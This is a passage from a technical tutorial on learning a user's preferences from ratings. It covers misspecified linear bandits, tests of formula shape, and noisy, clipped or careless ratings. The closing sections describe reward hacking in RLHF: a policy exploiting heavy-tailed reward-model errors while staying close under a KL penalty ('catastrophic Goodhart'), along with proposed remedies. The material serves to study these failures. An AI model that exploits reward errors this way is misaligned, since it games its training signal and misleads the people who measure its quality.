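The available outputs may also change from one request to the next. Lattimore and colleagues give an example where this makes LinUCB, the upper-confidence rule used for Yahoo's news, fail. For the first half of the rounds, only outputs with tiny features are available, and a misfit of ε reverses the sign of their utilities, so LinUCB learns weights with the wrong signs. In the second half, it has to choose between an output worth ½ and one worth 0, but it estimates the first at about −½ and always picks the other. However small ε is, this happens if the first half is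 long enough. An assistant that learns from tiny differences in length and then chooses between very short and very long answers runs a similar risk.

### Later results

Lattimore and colleagues corrected LinUCB by adding a bonus for possible misfit, but the designer has to know ε. *Smooth Bandit Optimization* (2020) also modifies an upper-confidence rule for a known ε, with a misfit term of order dTε, which is larger by a factor of √d. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could handle changing outputs without knowing ε. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) gives one for outputs that vary at random, at the price of an extra logarithm, and *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the result to sets of outputs that depend on the previous set. (Both print the misfit term as ε√(dT), but the bound they build on is proportional to T.)

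*Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) shows that, without a known upper limit on the misfit ε, a system that has to identify the best outputs gains nothing from the features. This doesn't contradict the regret bounds, which hold for an unknown ε but guarantee little when it is large.

Other work removes the linear term by restricting where the misfit can occur. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows the formula's error at each output to grow in proportion to how much worse that output is than the best one. If the proportion is small enough, the average regret falls to zero. This requires the formula to be exact at the best output, which a designer can't check before finding that output. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies problems in which LinUCB's regret remains of order d√T even though the formula predicts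 badly. For example, if a user's utility is 2 + 3x² for an answer of length x, a straight line misjudges the utility of most lengths but still ranks the longest answer first.

*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) applies a similar analysis to changing tastes. It divides the rounds into blocks, treats the weights as fixed within each block, and counts the drift as misfit. If utility drifts by 0.02 stars per rating, a block of ten ratings has a misfit of about 0.1 stars. Longer blocks reduce noise but increase the misfit, and choosing a forgetting factor involves the same tradeoff.

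### Testing the shape

The simplest test is to plot the residuals, the ratings minus the predictions, against each feature. If the formula is right, they scatter around zero everywhere. In the running example, the assistant fits a straight line to many ratings at five lengths, and the table shows the average residual at each length.

| Length | True utility | Prediction of the line | Average residual |
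|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 4.15 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | 4.15 | 3.95 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.15 | 3.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.75 | 3.55 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.95 | 3.35 | −0.4 |

The arch shows that the formula needs a curved term, but with 30 ratings the average at each length has noise of 0.37 stars, about as much as the largest residual. Adding x² as a feature combines the evidence from all five lengths into one weight. The estimate of that weight would average −5, with a standard error of 2.5, so a test at the usual 5% level would detect the curvature about half the time.

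Held-out ratings test a formula's predictions directly. With least squares, the system doesn't have to refit the formula each time it leaves out a rating, because the held-out residual is the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where h is the rating's weight in its own prediction. With one rating at each of the five lengths, h is 0.6 at the ends, so a residual of −0.4 becomes −1. But noise hides most differences between formulas. Even if the system knew the best line and the true curve exactly, it would need nearly 120 held-out ratings before the gap in their squared errors reached two standard errors.

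A harder test is to leave out all ratings of one kind of output and check whether the formula works there without data. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm collects k ratings for each of d + 1 outputs, fits the weights to d of them, and predicts the last one's average rating. If the interval around the prediction overlaps the interval from that output's own ratings, the algorithm uses OFUL. Otherwise it ignores the features and learns each output's average separately, with a regret of order √(NT) for N outputs. The test detects a wrong formula only if most outputs deviate from it, since it would probably miss a single odd one.

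One test of the algorithm used Yahoo search results that people had rated from 0 to 4, grouped into 500 clusters with 50 features. The algorithm correctly rejected the linear formula after 3,570 rounds, with 70 ratings for each of 51 clusters. With ten ratings each, it wrongly accepted the formula and had high regret. The residuals of a linear fit averaged 0.15 points, with a maximum of 0.67. Each cluster average came from about 40 ratings, so sampling noise may explain much of the typical residual. The data are therefore weak evidence that people's preferences are far from linear in these features.

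Applying the same test to the three-weight quadratic for one user requires ratings at a fourth length. With three ratings at each of the lengths 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the gap between the predicted and observed averages at 1/3 has a typical error of 0.77 stars. Twelve ratings can therefore reveal only misfits of about 1.5 stars or more.

Because all users share the same formula, a designer can pool these tests. With 30 ratings from each of 20 users, the average weight on x² has a standard error of 0.55 if the users have similar tastes. But the average can hide a minority with different tastes. If 80% of users have a weight of −5 and the rest like both extremes, with a weight of +4, the average is −3.2, which looks like an ordinary, slightly flatter peak. The spread of the individual estimates reveals the minority, because their standard deviation is about 4.4, compared with 2.5 from noise alone.

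If the tests reject the formula and only a few kinds of output matter, the designer can drop the curve and estimate an average rating for each kind. Short, medium and long answers require three averages, as many as the quadratic has weights, and these averages can represent a user who prefers both short and long answers to medium ones.

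## When the noise assumptions fail

Tests of a formula's shape compare its residuals with the noise, so they depend on what the designer assumes about the noise. So do the guarantees for least squares and for the bandit algorithms, which typically assume that:

- the noise averages zero for every output
- its variance is finite or, for OFUL, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution
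- it doesn't depend on earlier ratings
- the system knows the features exactly.

The usual margins of error also assume that the noise is equally large for every output. One user's ratings can break any of these assumptions. Some failures only make the estimate less precise than it seems, while others bias it.

### Measuring the noise

To measure the noise, a designer can have the user rate the same output twice. The utility and any recurring error cancel when we subtract one rating from the other, and the difference has a variance of 2σ². With n repeated outputs, the estimate is

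σ̂² = (sum of the squared differences) / 2n

If a user rates five outputs twice and the two ratings differ by 0, 1, −1, 2 and 0 stars, the estimated standard deviation of the noise in a single rating, σ̂, is √(6/10), or 0.77 stars. Even with ten repeats, σ̂ is typically off by 22%, so designers usually need to pool repeats from many users.

If a user rates the same answer twice within minutes, the noise looks too small, because the user may remember the first rating and any mood that affects both ratings cancels out. After several months, a change of taste would count as noise. Repeated ratings can't reveal systematic error, but they help to test the formula. The residuals include both noise and the formula's misfit, so if their variance is clearly larger than the noise variance estimated from repeated ratings, the formula is wrong.

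The noise also limits how well any method can predict ratings. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* describes a user study on a film site that measured this limit, the "magic barrier". Studies differ on how noisy ratings are. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) reports that 49% of people gave the same film trailer three or more different ratings, over three times the share that Jasberg and Sizov found.

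Few figures exist for AI outputs. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated even their strong preferences in only 34 of 46 cases. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and in 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. If every changed rating moved by one point, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.41 points for overall similarity and 0.32 for similarity of meaning. The noise may differ when people rate how much they like an answer.

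In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for PRISM participants who had scored nearly the same exchange more than once. They found 683 such pairs of scores, of which 136 differed by at least 15 points out of 100. If the noise is normally distributed, this share implies a σ of about 8 points, or 0.3 stars on a five-star scale. But they also report an average difference of 23.7 points with a standard deviation of 22.2, which implies a σ of 23 points, or 0.9 stars. The reported share and average can both be right only if the 136 pairs differed by nearly 59 points on average, yet the 44 of them with identical prompts, responses and models differed by only 35. These 44 pairs can't show which σ is right, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. The 0.9 stars of noise in the answer-length example is therefore plausible,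 but the true noise could be much lower.

### Ratings at the edge of the scale

Noise can't push a rating above five stars on a five-star scale. This limit, called clipping, breaks the first assumption. Suppose noise adds or removes one star with equal probability. An answer worth 4.8 stars then gets 5 or 3.8, an average of 4.4, and an answer worth 4.2 gets 5 or 3.2, an average of 4.1. The noise averages −0.4 for the first answer and −0.1 for the second, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.6 stars to 0.3, and more ratings won't restore it.

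Clipping keeps outputs in the right order if the noise is the same for all of them, but it can reverse the order if the noise differs. An answer worth 4.6 stars with noise of plus or minus one star averages 4.3, while an answer worth 4.4 with noise of plus or minus 0.2 stars averages 4.4. The system would then rank the worse answer higher because its ratings are less noisy.

Clipping at five stars is a serious problem mainly for users who like nearly everything, and many five-star ratings are the warning sign. In the answer-length example, with normally distributed noise of 0.9 stars, clipping reduces the gap between the best and worst lengths only from 1.8 stars to 1.7, because even the best length is worth just 4.2 stars.

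Censored regression corrects for clipping by treating five stars as "five or more". For ratings below five, it uses the normal density of the error. For a rating of five, it uses the probability

P(y = 5) = Φ((u − 5)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it chooses the weights that make all the ratings together most probable. With noise of 0.9 stars, this probability is 41% for an answer worth 4.8 and 19% for one worth 4.2, so the share of fives helps to tell the two apart.

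Ordinal regression also allows for uneven steps between stars. It assumes that the user has four thresholds, c₁ to c₄, and gives k stars or fewer with probability

P(y ≤ k) = Φ((c_k − u)/σ)

The model has two more parameters than least squares with a known form of noise. Its thresholds replace the constant and σ, because the data can't determine those two separately from the thresholds. With 30 ratings from one user, it is safer to start from thresholds estimated from many users. Neither method helps with a user who gives everything five stars, so the designer then needs a finer scale or comparisons.

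### Moods that affect many ratings

When a mood affects a whole series of ratings, their errors are correlated, and averaging removes less of the error. By the earlier formula for raters who share working conditions, averaging 100 ratings whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces the error only as much as averaging about 4.8 independent ones. If each error has variance 1, the mean has a standard error of 0.46 stars, compared with 0.10 for independent errors. Even unlimited ratings would not bring it below about 0.45. Least squares doesn't account for this correlation by itself, so the margins it reports are far too narrow. OFUL's ellipsoid is also too narrow, because an error in one rating makes another in the same direction more likely.

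The effect of a shared mood depends on when the user sees each output. Suppose the 100 ratings are split equally between short and long answers. If the user gives all of them in one mood, the mood cancels out of the comparison, and the estimated difference between short and long answers has a standard error of 0.18 stars, slightly better than the 0.20 for independent errors. If the user rates all the short answers in one mood and all the long ones in another, the standard error is 0.66 stars. The session offsets described earlier therefore need ratings of answers of different lengths within each session.

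When a user's mood affects all the ratings in a session, the residuals show runs of the same sign. The average product of two residuals from the same session estimates their covariance, which generalised least squares uses to weight the ratings. This estimate is poor with only three or four sessions, so spreading rating requests over many days helps more than using a better formula.

### Noise of different sizes

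Noise can also be larger for some outputs than for others. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) reports that two trained annotators, who scored model responses from 1 to 5 with a rubric, gave identical scores 52.2% of the time. They agreed most often on the lowest score and least often on the highest. This suggests that bad answers may be easier to score consistently than good ones, although the disagreement could reflect differences between the annotators' standards as well as noise.

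Unequal noise does not bias least squares when the formula is right, but it wastes information. Suppose a user rates an answer once after trying its advice, with noise of 0.5 stars, and once in a hurry, with noise of 1.5. The plain average has a typical error of 0.79 stars, so throwing away the hurried rating would be better. Weighted least squares minimises

the sum of (y − φᵀθ)² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the noise of rating i. It gives the careful rating nine times the weight of the hurried one and has a typical error of 0.47 stars. In recursive least squares, the designer replaces the 1 in the gain's denominator with the rating's noise variance relative to a standard rating.

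A plot of squared residuals against the predicted rating, or against the kind of feedback, shows whether the noise varies. Estimating a separate variance for each output from two or three ratings is risky, because three identical ratings would give an estimated variance of zero and so receive unlimited weight. It is safer to estimate variances for a few broad groups, using ratings from many users.

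### Careless ratings and heavy tails

Some ratings contain almost no information about the output. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found scores of 47 and 91 for responses that repeated the participant's own prompt. One participant scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classify 25 of the 44 identical repeats as "non-attitudes", answers from people who had no real preference. This classification relies on their own judgement of whether anyone could care about the content.

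If a fraction f of ratings are random clicks that average three stars, the average rating becomes

(1 − f)u + 3f

With f = 0.2, the gap between the best and worst lengths shrinks from 1.8 stars to 1.44, but the best length stays at 0.4. If the user is more careless with longer answers, and f rises steadily from 0 for the shortest to 0.5 for the longest, the apparent best length falls to 0.33.

Occasional misclicks call for a different remedy, because least squares squares each residual and so gives large errors great influence. The Huber loss is squared for small residuals and linear for large ones:

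r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, otherwise k|r| − k²/2

A common choice for the Huber threshold k is about 1.35σ, or 1.2 stars here. Suppose nine ratings of an answer are 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and a tenth is a misclick of one star. The misclick lowers the mean from 4 to 3.7, but lowers the Huber estimate only to 3.87. The Huber loss is convex, so a simple search finds the best weights. However, it can't protect the fit from a misclick that is the only rating at an extreme answer length, because the fitted curve will pass close to that rating and leave it with a small residual.

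Heavy tails are a bigger danger with unbounded signals such as reading time than with five-star ratings, because a five-star scale limits the size of errors. Suppose a user spends 40, 50, 60, 45, 55, 50, 60 and 40 seconds on eight answers, then leaves a ninth open for an hour. The mean is 444 seconds. Truncation caps each value at a limit, say 120 seconds, which brings the mean down to 58. The median of means splits the values into groups, averages each group and takes the middle average. With three groups of three in this order, the averages are 50, 50 and 1,233, so the estimate is 50. The median of means works as long as fewer than half of the groups contain an extreme value.

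Heavy tails also slow down learning. Suppose the noise has finite moments only up to order 1 + a, with a between 0 and 1. A robust average of n ratings then has an error of order n^(−a/(1+a)). Adding this up over T rounds gives a regret of order T^(1/(1+a)), which robust algorithms for linear bandits achieve, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d. This is the usual √T with finite variance (a = 1) and T^(2/3) with a = ½. These rates assume that the designer knows something about the tails, and Ji and colleagues showed that a rule can fail when the shape of the noise is unknown.

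If someone can change the ratings by up to C stars in total, algorithms that are given C can limit regret to the order of d√T + dC, again ignoring logarithms. This helps when only a few ratings are corrupted. If one rating in ten is off by two stars, C is 0.2T, and the bound grows linearly with T.

Careless raters are hard to remove. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences, and that reward models trained on such unstable labels scored no worse on standard metrics. A designer therefore has to include checks, such as repeated outputs or answers with obvious faults.

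Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also shift the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave scores 13 points higher on average. Dropping inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient. Part of this link may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

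### Errors in the features

The system knows an answer's length exactly, but it has to estimate features such as formality or helpfulness, often with another language model. Errors in a feature have a different effect from errors in ratings. With one feature, the estimated weight approaches

θ · var(x) / [var(x) + var(n)]

where var(x) is the variance of the true feature and var(n) that of its measurement error. If formality has variance 1 and its measurement error has variance 0.5, a true weight of 1.5 stars shrinks to 1.0. More ratings won't correct this.

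Merlis, Jang and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Online Linear Regression with Paid Stochastic Features*, give the general version. If Σ is the average of φφᵀ for the true features and N is the same average for their measurement errors, the weights that predict best from the noisy features are

(Σ + N)⁻¹Σθ

With several features, the weights don't all shrink. Suppose a user values helpfulness with a weight of 1 and doesn't care about length. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the measurement error in helpfulness also has variance 1. The formula gives helpfulness a weight of 0.39 and length a weight of 0.37. Length acts as a second measure of helpfulness, so the assistant would learn to write longer answers for a user who doesn't care about length.

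These distorted weights are still the right ones for predicting ratings of answers like those in the data, but not for deciding what to write, because padding an answer makes it longer without making it more helpful. The residuals don't reveal the problem, so the designer has to score the features of some answers twice and compare the scores.

Averaging four independent measurements of formality would raise the estimated weight from 1.0 to 1.33 stars. A language model can easily repeat the measurement, but averaging does not remove errors it makes every time. The other remedy is to subtract N from the average of φφᵀ before solving for the weights. With few ratings, the resulting matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which makes the weights useless.

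Merlis and colleagues study a system that can pay for more accurate features. Its regret is the difference between its total prediction error plus payments and the same total for the best fixed payment and weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret over T rounds grows as √T if the amount of noise each payment removes is known in advance, and as T^(2/3) if it isn't. Without feature noise, it would grow only as ln T.

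### A user who is still learning

A new user may not know how useful a detailed answer is until they have worked through several, so their early ratings contain an error that shrinks with experience. Suppose the user underrates the k-th detailed answer by 1/√k stars on average. After 16 ratings, the average rating is still 0.42 stars too low, although the bias in the latest rating is only 0.25 stars. Dropping the first eight ratings reduces the bias in the average to 0.29 stars, but with noise of 0.9 stars per rating, the total error falls only from 0.47 to 0.43 because fewer ratings average out less noise.

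The greater danger is that the system stops showing detailed answers because of the low early ratings, so the user never learns their value. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, model this loop. The system offers two items, the user picks one, and the user learns only from the item picked. After t rounds, the user's error about an item with features φ is at most

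c · t^γ · √(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

where V is the sum of φφᵀ over everything the user has tried, plus a term for earlier experience. The user is therefore a poor judge of items unlike those they know. A small γ means that the user learns quickly. The user may also favour or avoid unfamiliar items.

Yao and colleagues' algorithm, RAES, maintains an ellipsoid of possible weights and cuts parts of it away based on the user's choices. An inexperienced user's choice could cut away the true weights, so RAES decides at each step whether to cut. Its regret is of order d²T^(1/2 + γ), ignoring logarithms. At γ = ½, the user's estimate need not improve at all, and regret grows in proportion to T. They tested the algorithm only on synthetic data.

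As a user learns what they like, their residuals move towards zero with each additional output of the same kind they see. A change of taste would instead make the residuals depend on how much time has passed. But some users may have no settled taste to discover. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct a preference when asked for one, in which case their errors need not shrink with experience.

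### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Even when the noise meets every assumption, the output with the highest estimate tends to be overrated, as in the earlier example of two equally good outputs. Suppose an assistant writes eight drafts whose true utilities vary around 3.5 stars with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.45 stars. On average, the draft with the highest prediction is predicted at 4.57 stars but is worth only 4.18, which is still much better than the 3.5 stars expected from choosing at random.

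The largest error grows with the number of drafts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, consider errors that exceed a large x with probability of about exp(−xᵃ). The largest of n such errors grows as (ln n)^(1/a). Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 multiplies it by about 1.7 for normal errors (a = 2) and by about nine for a = ½.

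The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, with less certain estimates shrunk more. Suppose one answer format has an estimate of 4.7 stars from a single rating, and another has 4.2 stars from nine ratings. With noise of 0.9 stars and the same spread of utilities as before, the shrunken estimates are 3.9 and 4.1, so the second format is the better choice. The upper-confidence rule may still show the first, because rating it again would provide more information. That makes sense while the system is learning, but not when it makes a final choice.

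Shrinking every estimate by the same share is not enough if the noise varies with quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example. True utility follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact for outputs more than 1 away from the mean, while outputs closer to it have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Over a million times as many mediocre outputs as excellent ones then score above 6. If the system selects outputs above an ever higher score, their average utility never grows beyond 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because among the mediocre outputs the better ones need less luck.)

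### Heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward

Selection is most extreme in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. Developers try to limit the exploitation of errors in the score by penalizing the model for moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) over the new model's responses, where p is a response's probability under the new model and q is its probability under the original.

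Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true utility plus an error and prove that the penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning here that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential. The new model can raise the total probability of responses with a reward above t to 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average reward. The table shows how far this moves the new model from the original when the original probability is exp(−√t). The last column gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, ln E[p/q], where E is the average over the new model's responses.

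| Reward threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.68 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 | 977 |

As t grows, the KL penalty for the same gain in average reward approaches zero. If true utility is light-tailed, a model so close to the original can't have much higher utility, so the extra reward is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

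The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find them. It assumes that the reward has no upper limit, and capping the reward prevents the failure. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises utility without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for ordinary text from a language model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring text found an example that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the original model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing that text 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. The result is therefore a warning about future rewards rather than an explanation of known failures. It also can't arise from star ratings directly, though a formula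 fitted to them can predict 12 stars for an unusual output unless the designer caps its predictions.

Later work has tested the role of independence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had also concluded that the tail of the error decides whether pushing a measure too far is useful, useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on utility. If both are normal with mean zero, utility has variance v, the error has variance w and their covariance is c, then outputs with a score of m have an average utility of

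m(v + c) / (v + w + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi require utility to vary more than the error does, which ensures that utility rises with the score. If this condition fails, selecting for higher scores can lower utility even when the error has light tails. For example, if utility has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score lowers utility by a quarter of a point, because the score overrates the worst outputs most. In their heavy-tailed example, where large errors also tend to accompany low utility, selecting for higher scores pushes utility towards its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter.

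*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) offers another explanation for models with high reward and low utility at moderate KL divergence: the original model only approximates behaviour that people trust. The paper proposes using a base model that asks for help when it is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues keep the penalty but replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The Rényi divergence grows as the new model concentrates on ever rarer responses (last column of the table), so the penalty for the same trick rises instead of falling. For tails of the form exp(−xᵃ), they prove that limiting this divergence also limits how far the reward can rise. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, the new penalty kept the reward closer to a more trusted score than the KL penalty did. But limiting the reward's rise doesn't ensure that the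 remaining rise reflects true utility.
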